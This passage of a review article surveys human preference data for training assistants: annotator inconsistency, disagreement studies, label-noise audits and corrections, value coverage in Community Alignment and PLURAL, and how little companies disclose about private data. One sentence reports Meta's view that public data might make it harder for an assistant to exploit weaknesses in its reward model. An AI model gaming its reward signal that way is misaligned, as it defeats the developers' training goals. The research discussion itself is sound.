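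In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this to mean that inconsistency shifts the labels in one direction instead of averaging out. But the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may arise partly because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore favour strict raters, whether or not they think more carefully. The researchers leave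 open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention, a simpler explanation for inconsistent answers, because the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. Earlier work on repeated moral questions supports their argument. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which is the opposite of what haste would produce. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's answers were least stable on difficult scenarios, where they also agreed least with each other. This overlap makes instability and disagreement especially hard to separate.

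Ghafouri and colleagues propose building checks into new datasets.

| Check | What developers would do | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat some items in a later session | Non-attitudes |
| Wording | Ask about the same content in different words | Constructed preferences |
| Order | Randomise the order of the responses | People who take the first acceptable option |
| Meaning | Ask several questions about one quality and compare annotators | Different readings of a word such as "helpful" |

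The check on meaning is necessary because two people can each label consistently even if one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other reads it as "emotionally supportive". Relabeling every item would be expensive, but relabeling a small sample would show roughly how stable the labels are.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several of HelpSteer2's creators, examined the disagreements that NVIDIA had filtered out. In *Diverging Preferences*, they used all the annotations for about 12,000 pairs and derived each annotator's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness scores. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389, far below the 0.791 for helpfulness in the final dataset. The figures aren't directly comparable, because subtracting one noisy score from another gives a noisier result, but they show how different agreement in the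 same project can look before and after filtering.

Annotators clearly disagreed on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where people had only slight preferences or saw a tie. The rate was 39% in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

Three of the researchers then looked for the causes in 50 new cases from each dataset. A case could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
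|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. In another example, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduces itself as a server, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

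Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If two answers differ in length, one annotator may care about length while another clicks carelessly. The table is therefore better evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about than of why each annotator chose an answer.

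Reward models trained in the usual way score two responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagree as when they agree. One regression model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the preferred response an average of 1.57 points higher than the other where annotators agreed. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34 points. An assistant trained with this reward model would learn to favour one side almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

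Three or four labels per item are also too few to measure reliably how a population is divided. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and its majority will choose B 35% of the time. With a panel of 25, the majority will choose B about 15% of the time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 labels per item on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each of 50 prompts, people rated 15 responses and compared 10 pairs of responses, which gave 31,250 labels in total. For some pairs, the labels were split almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

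The researchers also scored the responses with 56 language models, 6 leading reward models and 4 language models acting as judges. The scores correlated less with average human ratings when responses were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations usually fall when the items being compared are nearly equal. But it still matters for training, because if people like two metaphors equally on average and the reward model consistently scores one higher, RLHF will make the other rarer.

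### Checking labels against another judge

When each pair has only one label, auditors need another standard to check it against. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to check five public datasets used for DPO. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often on a dataset of code, where a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to see. HelpSteer's chosen and rejected responses often had nearly the same score.

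The 20–30% figure isn't the share of labels that are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes and people can reasonably choose either of two similar responses. Language models supplied some of the labels, including UltraFeedback's, so the audit doesn't measure only human reliability.

Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build UltraMix, a filtered mixture 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets. It gave better results, raising a Llama model's average over 14 tests from 53.96 to 56.04. They selected for prompt quality and type of task as well as agreement with the reward model, and found that no single filter was enough. The result shows that careful selection helps, but not that every pair they removed had a bad label.

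In one audit of HH-RLHF, the number of label errors found depended heavily on which model checked the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 in the dataset's test split. One language model judged 191 of the labels to be wrong. At least two out of three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

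*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared labels with 21 written principles, using GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favoured. When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, choosing the other counted as arbitrary. Annotators did this in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

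But the principles came from a separate project, and Anthropic had told its workers to use their own judgement. A worker may have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. Reward models trained on the HH-RLHF labels contradicted the principles less often than the labels did, in about 22% of cases. This suggests that training averages out some of the workers' random choices, though not the patterns they share.

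### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers can measure the effect of noise directly by flipping labels on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) created labels from one large reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth, and then corrupted a known share of the labels. They trained a small model on these labels with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those it gave before DPO.

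Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. A simple calculation may explain part of this pattern. If a share f of the labels is flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2f of the total. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% shrinks this surplus by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 20%.

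Later tests also found that accuracy falls slowly at first as labels get noisier. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels arbitrary reduced a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. About half of the arbitrary labels would have been correct by chance, so this is closer to flipping 25% of the labels than 50%.

However, label errors can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B. The correct reward gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. If 10% of labels are flipped, 82% of the labels favour A and the gap shrinks to 1.52. If 30% are flipped, the gap is 0.66. The reward model still scores A higher, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it rewards the assistant much less for choosing A over B.

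*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this effect on HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses, though for a larger model this took about 33%. A model trained on purely random labels still ranked responses by length, so length can influence rewards even when the labels are unrelated to it.

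Developers can also correct for noise. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust the loss on the assumption that a known share ε of labels is flipped at random:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the loss is 0.313 for the correct label and 1.313 for the reversed one, and 10% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.1). The corrected losses are 0.188 and 1.438, respectively. Their average over the noisy labels is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, the same as the loss without noise.

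The correction works only if the assumption is true. If 10% of people really prefer the other response, the formula cancels out their preference as if it were a mistake. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more conflicting labels. Random flips are also a poor test of bias, because bias pushes many labels in the same direction, and collecting more labels won't cancel it out.

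### Filtering disagreement out or keeping it

Filtering makes most sense when there is a right answer. If four people accept a correct calculation and one rejects it, dropping the dissenting label probably removes an error. Gao and colleagues found that removing pairs on which a model had low confidence could help considerably, depending on the kind of noise. *RLTHF* (2025) instead reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disputed, and DPO then gave better results than with the original labels.

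For matters of taste or values, the same procedures can remove the people whose views are most important to include. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should reduce errors through training and clearer instructions, but preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake. They call for datasets to include each annotator's label, which would let researchers estimate how divided people are and measure how badly a model serves a minority. If an assistant has to give one answer, they suggest also recording the opposing reasons, as courts do when they publish a dissenting opinion with a binding ruling.

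Keeping the labels is easier than learning from them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. These models were better at recognising pairs on which annotators disagreed, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect result is 1.

Experiments on related tasks suggest that the gains from training on the full split of annotators' labels can be modest. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), this training raised accuracy on posts at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language from 0.595 to 0.605, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting each annotator's label separately made the model less accurate on disputed posts but also much less confident when it was wrong. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that adjusting the confidence of an already trained model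 recovered most of the information in annotators' disagreements about cyberbullying, and that training on the full set of labels closed only about a tenth of the remaining gap. Both studies classified short comments, so their results may not hold for judging an assistant's long answers.

Even that cheaper adjustment works best when the dataset keeps every annotator's label for a sample of items. A developer who prefers clean data can release a filtered version along with all the labels, and note why each excluded label was removed. Others could then restore a minority's ratings without restoring the misclicks.

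## Which tasks, languages and values the data can express

Even if a dataset keeps every annotator's label, the labels cover only the answers annotators saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular one about giving grief time. If all the candidate responses are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious answer can only pick the best of the secular ones. The dataset then records a preference for a secular answer, without showing that the annotator wanted a religious one.

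Value coverage is the range of human values a dataset can express, and it depends jointly on the prompts, candidate responses and annotators. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and faith could matter to the answer in 10% of them. If 15% of those include both a religious and a secular answer, 1,500 comparisons offer the choice. If 30% of annotators would choose the religious answer, about 450 comparisons record a preference for it. Doubling that share of annotators would raise the number to about 900. Keeping the original annotators but offering both answers 60% of the time would raise it to about 1,800.

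### Tasks and languages

A dataset can cover many topics but few kinds of task. Kilcher and colleagues used software to sort OpenAssistant's English messages into 33 topics, from cooking and music to biology and quantum physics. But few of the prompts include a long text to summarise or search, which is one reason NVIDIA collected HelpSteer. The training data for a reward model built on OpenAssistant therefore includes many good and bad explanations but very few summaries that leave out something important.

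OpenAssistant's guidelines narrowed the range further. The project asked volunteers not to write prompts that an assistant could only refuse, so the data probably contain few good refusals. If a user asked for an opinion, the reply had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting either. Volunteers also had to ignore their personal beliefs when ranking replies. These rules are sensible for a neutral assistant, but two volunteers with opposite views on euthanasia should have produced the same ranking if they followed them, so the data reflect differences in values only where volunteers departed from the guidelines.

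English and Spanish dominate OpenAssistant, and together with Russian, French and Italian they make up over 83% of the first release. The other 30 languages share at most about 27,000 messages, an average of roughly 900 each, including prompts that nobody answered. Most other public datasets are narrower. All of HH-RLHF's comparisons are in English, as are about 99% of PRISM's. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has a multilingual part and compar:IA is mostly French, though Zhang and colleagues knew of no public multilingual dataset of human preferences besides OpenAssistant.

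Adding a language doesn't necessarily add the values of the people who speak it. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that models built for particular regions often wrote the local language fluently but still reflected American values.

### Counting the values in a dataset

Researchers can examine which values a dataset covers by labeling its conversations with the values they involve. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories from the literature on ethics and the social study of technology. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. Their agreement on a shared test set of 200 items was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

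| Category | Share of items | An item in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | A user wants to rob their dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | A user compares an ethnic group to animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | A user feels anxious around people |
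| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | The fastest way to lose ten pounds |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | A user sees nothing wrong with hitting their dog |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Information and knowledge dominated all three. By this count, justice and rights made up 1.76% of HH-RLHF but only 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which concern answers to factual questions. The classifier was right on 84% of the 500 items checked.

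These figures mostly describe what people asked about. A question about military personnel involves knowledge, but a preference between two answers to it is weak evidence of how much anyone values knowledge. The chosen and rejected sides of HH-RLHF also had almost identical profiles. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of one and 33.71% of the other, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. Both sides of a comparison contain the same conversation up to the last response, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a longer conversation it would often have read the same text twice. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the workers were indifferent to justice.

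The audit is still useful for finding gaps. If only 203 of 6,501 items involve justice or rights, the dataset can't contain many preferences about them. Obi and colleagues accept that an uneven distribution may be harmless in some uses, but they mainly worry that so few examples can't capture the variety of cases in which rights matter.

To find out which values annotators could choose between, an auditor would have to count the comparisons in which the two responses reflect different values. The test of HH-RLHF against 21 written principles came closer to this by checking which response better fit each principle.

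### What people preferred and what models offered

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, are a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences* and worked in the opposite order. They surveyed people first, then checked whether language models produced the kinds of answers those people chose.

They described values using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

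- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason, individual autonomy and social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

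In a preliminary study, about 200 people in each of five countries judged chatbot answers and wrote their own. These two dimensions separated their preferences better than individualism or views on gender roles did.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's adults on age, gender, education and region. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and about 70% of them tested one of the two dimensions. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four answers each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

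A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 0 for a traditional or survival one. The researchers averaged these into one score per dimension. In every country, the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions, and the countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries on subjects such as abortion and the importance of God, but they didn't for everyday requests to a chatbot.

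The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from 2025 and earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used GPT-4o to classify where each answer fell relative to the balanced one, and its labels matched their own 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores were toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

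The 41% leaves out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer, so it is not the share of people whose values the models served. Participants picked the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With four answers to choose from, chance would give 25%. The researchers left these choices out because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other three answers, which gave that side two chances to win.

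The exclusion also leaves very little data per person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose a non-default answer to five or six of them, or fewer than three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. An average of three choices is very noisy. If the cut-off was 0.5 on both scales and people picked at random among the three remaining answers to three prompts per dimension, about 40% would reach the cut-off on both. The models' scores averaged many more prompts, so they would have clustered more tightly even if the models were just as varied as people.

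The survey is better evidence about individual choices than about types of people. Participants regularly chose answers that expressed traditional or survival values when offered them, but the models rarely wrote any. When each model answered the same prompt four times, at least one of its answers expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

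The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival answers. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but neutrality, saving time and removing economic barriers to knowledge in Hindi.

### Asking one model for four different answers

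Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling from a model several times, independently. Each answer then has the same small chance of being unusual. If 4% of a model's answers to a prompt are traditional, a set of four includes at least one with probability

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

which happens to match the average in the survey. To raise this to 60%, an annotator would need to read 23 answers. Real prompts vary, and for some of them a model might never write a traditional answer however often it tried.

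Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, and the range of values in a model's answers. Raising the temperature can change how a model phrases its advice without changing the advice itself.

They proposed negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. Their version needs only one instruction, which asks the model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output. Because the model writes the answers one after another, it can make each differ from those before it.

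A user told GPT-4o that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four answers generated independently all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four answers together, one said that procrastinating may be a sign of needing a break or some company, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator's choice among the second set reveals something about how they see work and rest.

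This instruction, which mentioned neither value, raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, averaged over the models. The models could evidently already write such answers but seldom did so by default.

### Can a model learn values from these answers?

More varied candidate responses are useful only if training can learn from the differences between them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B.

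The study replaced PRISM's human choices with those of GPT-4o, which picked the response that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. It then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods. The simplest put ten examples of chosen responses in the prompt. The others were SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own responses to the same prompt. GPT-4o also judged how often the adjusted model expressed the target value more strongly than the original model, with 50% meaning no change.

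The table gives the average over both Llama models and all four target values.

| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| SFT | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| DPO after SFT | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO after SFT | 53% | 56% | 75% |

With independent samples, most results were close to chance. GPT-4o often had to choose the most traditional of several answers that were hardly traditional, and the software broke ties arbitrarily. Using 21 models added variety in style but not much in values. The three training methods still reached 60–65% on survival values with PRISM's original responses, so those responses had some use.

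The 24 individual results for SFT, DPO and GRPO with varied candidates range from 55% to 96%, and seven are below 70%. Zhang and colleagues summarize them as around 70–90%. Varied candidates also did not help in every case, although the paper describes the gain as universal. When the smaller Llama model had only examples in its prompt, its win rate for survival values was 43% with the varied candidates and 49% with PRISM's originals.

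GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the grades. This is a reasonable way to test the independent samples, though it looks circular, because the test measures whether a model can learn a given judge's preferences from the data. Training mostly failed even though GPT-4o applied the same standard throughout. That conclusion would hold even if GPT-4o somewhat misunderstood traditional values.

The success with varied candidates is harder to interpret. A model could earn a high grade by repeating stock phrases about family or faith that the judge, GPT-4o, associates with tradition. In a hand-labelled sample of 120 comparisons, the judge was right about 86% of the time on traditional values and 78% on survival values. Nobody asked people with traditional values whether they preferred the new answers. Zhang and colleagues call this positive result the weaker of the two because they tested only two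 dimensions. Failure on such broad differences surely means a dataset misses finer ones too, but a dataset could express both dimensions and still miss much else, such as views on animals, privacy or the duties of friends.

### What Community Alignment contains

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries as the survey. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In each comparison, an annotator chose one response out of four, so the data can be split into about 700,000 pairs. An early round ran in April and May 2025, and a later one in September and October added people from groups that were scarce in the first.

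Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, four per turn. In the first turn, three were varied and one was the default, and in later turns all four were varied. Annotators began with prompts that Meta supplied and then wrote their own, about something important to them or related to their values. Meta told them to rely only on their own opinion, the opposite of OpenAssistant's rule. They also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

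The dataset has an unusually large number of repeated judgments, both per prompt and per annotator. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a sample of 200 annotators who each supplied at least 50 usable pairs in English, with a median of 225. That is about ten times as much data per person as PRISM offers. If a study finds no personal differences, the extra data makes it easier to tell whether the annotators have similar preferences or the sample was too small to show differences.

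However, the prompts that many people judged are also the least controversial. Meta used Llama to draft the supplied prompts, with instructions to avoid politics, human rights, misinformation, and physical and mental health, among other subjects. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the answers to those. Community Alignment is therefore much better at showing how ten or more people divide over a travel plan or a career decision than over abortion or immigration.

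The annotators are not representative of their countries either. They all needed some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's contractor had to check the explanations, so the Hindi data come only from Hindi speakers who also know English. In the US, about 77% of annotators had a degree, and in India 69% were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Meta also offers a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but warns that they aren't matched on education.

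### How others have used and criticised it

Reward models trained on the new data may still serve some annotators badly. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 small reward models on PRISM and 25 on the balanced English part of Community Alignment, leaving out a different group of people each time. This let them compare how well the models predicted a person's choices when trained with and without that person's data.

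On Community Alignment, the models did much worse at predicting choices by people with no more than a secondary education when those people weren't in the training data. Imai and colleagues also found weaker results for education groups that supplied few comparisons. But education may not be the cause. Almost everyone in this group joined in the later round of collection, and something about that round, such as how the contractor recruited people, could explain the result equally well. Verhoeven and colleagues also found no difference in the group's English or in the topics they discussed.

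The same experiments suggest an advantage of taking all the candidates from one model. In PRISM, the strongest influence on a reward model's predictions was which of the 21 models had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise and favour the style of popular models. Community Alignment prevents that shortcut because the same model wrote all four responses. But the dataset can contain only values that Llama 3.3 70B can and will express, as that model portrays them.

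Agarwal and colleagues also argue that five countries are very few and that preferences between ordinary chatbot answers don't isolate the values behind them. Their own dataset, PLURAL, starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which has representative samples from 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's survey answers into dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with one response that fits the person's stated values and another that doesn't. PLURAL has about 500,000 of these response pairs, all in English.

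Researchers compared PLURAL with Community Alignment by training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one country's data at a time. They measured how closely the model's answers to 900 dilemmas matched that country's scores in GLOBE, a study of the values of middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the error by 27.7% for India and by smaller amounts for the other four countries tested. Community Alignment helped moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. When asked which answers were more typical of local values, Indians chose the PLURAL model over the Community Alignment model 62% of the time, and Brazilians did so 52% of the time.

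This is a fair test of whether a dataset can teach a model a country's average values. But Meta designed Community Alignment mainly to capture differences between individuals, and its own survey had found little difference between countries. PLURAL is also limited because its respondents answered survey questions and never saw the chatbot responses they are recorded as preferring. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important may still want a secular answer about a work problem.

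Better coverage in the data doesn't guarantee varied models. Models trained for different countries with DPO on PLURAL kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries' real profiles. Models trained with SFT kept 30%, so some of the loss comes from the training method.

The PLURAL models barely moved towards their countries' scores on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible, because matching those scores more closely could require a model to endorse views such as that men have more right to a job than women. Where survey respondents held that view, PLURAL includes responses that defend it and marks them as preferred. PLURAL's creators leave developers to decide which of these preferences a model should act on.

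## How public data compare with companies' private data

Outsiders know little about the preference data used to train the leading assistants. Meta's 2023 description of its Llama 2 data is still the most detailed account of a large private collection.

### What companies have disclosed

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports collecting 1,418,091 comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, picked one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, and the average batch, at about 100,000 comparisons, was over nine times the size of HelpSteer2.

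Meta also trained its reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons, roughly as many as in its private collection. Over a million of the public comparisons came from StackExchange votes, and only about 166,000 came from HH-RLHF. Conversations in Meta's private data averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 in HH-RLHF.

A year later, Meta gave less detail about the volume of data for Llama 3. As Wang and colleagues point out in their HelpSteer2 paper, Meta gave a single figure of 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Annotators edited some of the chosen responses, producing a three-way ranking with the edited version on top.

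Other companies have also become less open. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) graded the public documents for six model families on ten questions, such as how many comparisons the developers collected and how they chose annotators. Only early work on GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades.

| Company | Most detailed disclosure | Later models, up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT: 40 contractors, comparisons for 33,000 training prompts | No figures |
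| Anthropic | HH-RLHF: about 160,000 comparisons, released to the public | Outside platforms manage the workers; no figures |
| Meta | Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches | Llama 3: six rounds; Llama 4: a mix of human and synthetic data |
| Google | Gemini and Gemma: human raters compared responses | No figures |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2: annotators ranked several responses | Volume unclear |

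It is unclear how much preference data Alibaba uses, partly because Chalkidis lists the amount as unavailable in one place and gives a figure in the millions of pairs for Qwen 2.5 in another.

New laws have revealed little about companies' private data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires AI developers to summarise their training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, human trainers and researchers among the company's sources but omits how much feedback each group gave. The law firm Goodwin (2026) concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had written their summaries to meet the law's minimum requirements while protecting trade secrets.

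The European Union asks AI companies to disclose more about their training data, but its form has no section for human feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. OpenAI also used synthetic data from its earlier models and hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. OpenAI doesn't separate preference labels from other human-made data.

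Outsiders don't know how many human comparisons OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their current models, who makes the comparisons, what instructions the annotators follow, or how often new labels replace old ones. Chalkidis found that the documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't make clear whether human preference data were used at all.

Secrecy is one likely reason companies say little about their human preference data. Chalkidis suggests others, including a shift of attention to new abilities, a lack of new methods worth reporting, and the growing use of AI feedback. Chalkidis also cites journalists' reports that companies have outsourced much of the work of producing this data to poorer countries, which the companies' own documents don't mention.

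### Public reward models on Meta's comparisons

Meta tested two public reward models and GPT-4 on comparisons it had kept out of training. The table shows how often each agreed with the annotators. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Judge | Meta, helpfulness | Meta, safety | HH-RLHF, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% |
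| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | – |
| Meta's best reward model for each test | 63.2% | 64.5% | 72.0% |

On Meta's data, the two public models did little better than chance, and SteamSHP did worse than chance on safety. The gap between these models and Meta's reward models doesn't measure the value of private data alone, because Meta's models were much larger and had trained on comparisons from the same weekly batches as the test, made under the same guidelines.

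A controlled test would be to train the same base model twice, once on Meta's comparisons and once on an equal number of public ones. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have Meta's data.

Meta trained its first reward models on public data while its own collection was getting started, and later kept the public data, mixed with its own. It saw no harm from them in its experiments, and thought they might make it harder for the assistant to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

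### Four public datasets on the same base model

Public datasets are easier to compare with each other than with companies' private data. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B reward models on four public datasets and tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories, one of which, Chat-Hard, contains pairs that are difficult to tell apart.

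| Training data | Responses in dataset | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | About 59,400 | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | About 337,700 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2, the smallest dataset, came first overall, while HH-RLHF, which is almost 16 times as large, came third. More labels reduce random error, but a model can't learn a distinction from them if it is missing from the responses. HH-RLHF's responses came from 2022 models, and most of its pairs can't show the difference between a good answer and an excellent one by 2024 standards. HelpSteer2 has stronger responses and several ratings for each, filtered for agreement. Its lead is largest on Chat-Hard, where the difference between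 good and excellent answers matters most, but it tied for last on ordinary chat.

Wang and colleagues also credit their training method, in which the reward model predicts ratings instead of learning from comparisons. That can't be the main reason, because the original HelpSteer has the same five ratings and came last. They were more surprised by HelpSteer2's high score on reasoning, since they had removed prompts containing code. They suggest that learning to recognise factual errors may also help with reasoning.

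The test favoured HelpSteer2 in some ways. The researchers reused its training settings for the other datasets, which different settings might have suited better. They had also used RewardBench's prompts to choose the formula that turns five ratings into one reward.

The order also depends on what counts as a better response. In Prior Sets, an optional RewardBench category drawn from older preference datasets, the four datasets were nearly level, with HH-RLHF first at 68.8 and HelpSteer2 last at 66.5. HelpSteer2 is clearly the best of the four for RewardBench's main categories, but these results don't show that it predicts human choices better in general.

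RewardBench has since become too easy for the best reward models, which scored above 95 in 2025. RewardBench 2, released that year, uses new prompts and makes the model pick the best of several responses. On average, models scored about 20 points lower on it.

### SteerLM against Llama 2 Chat

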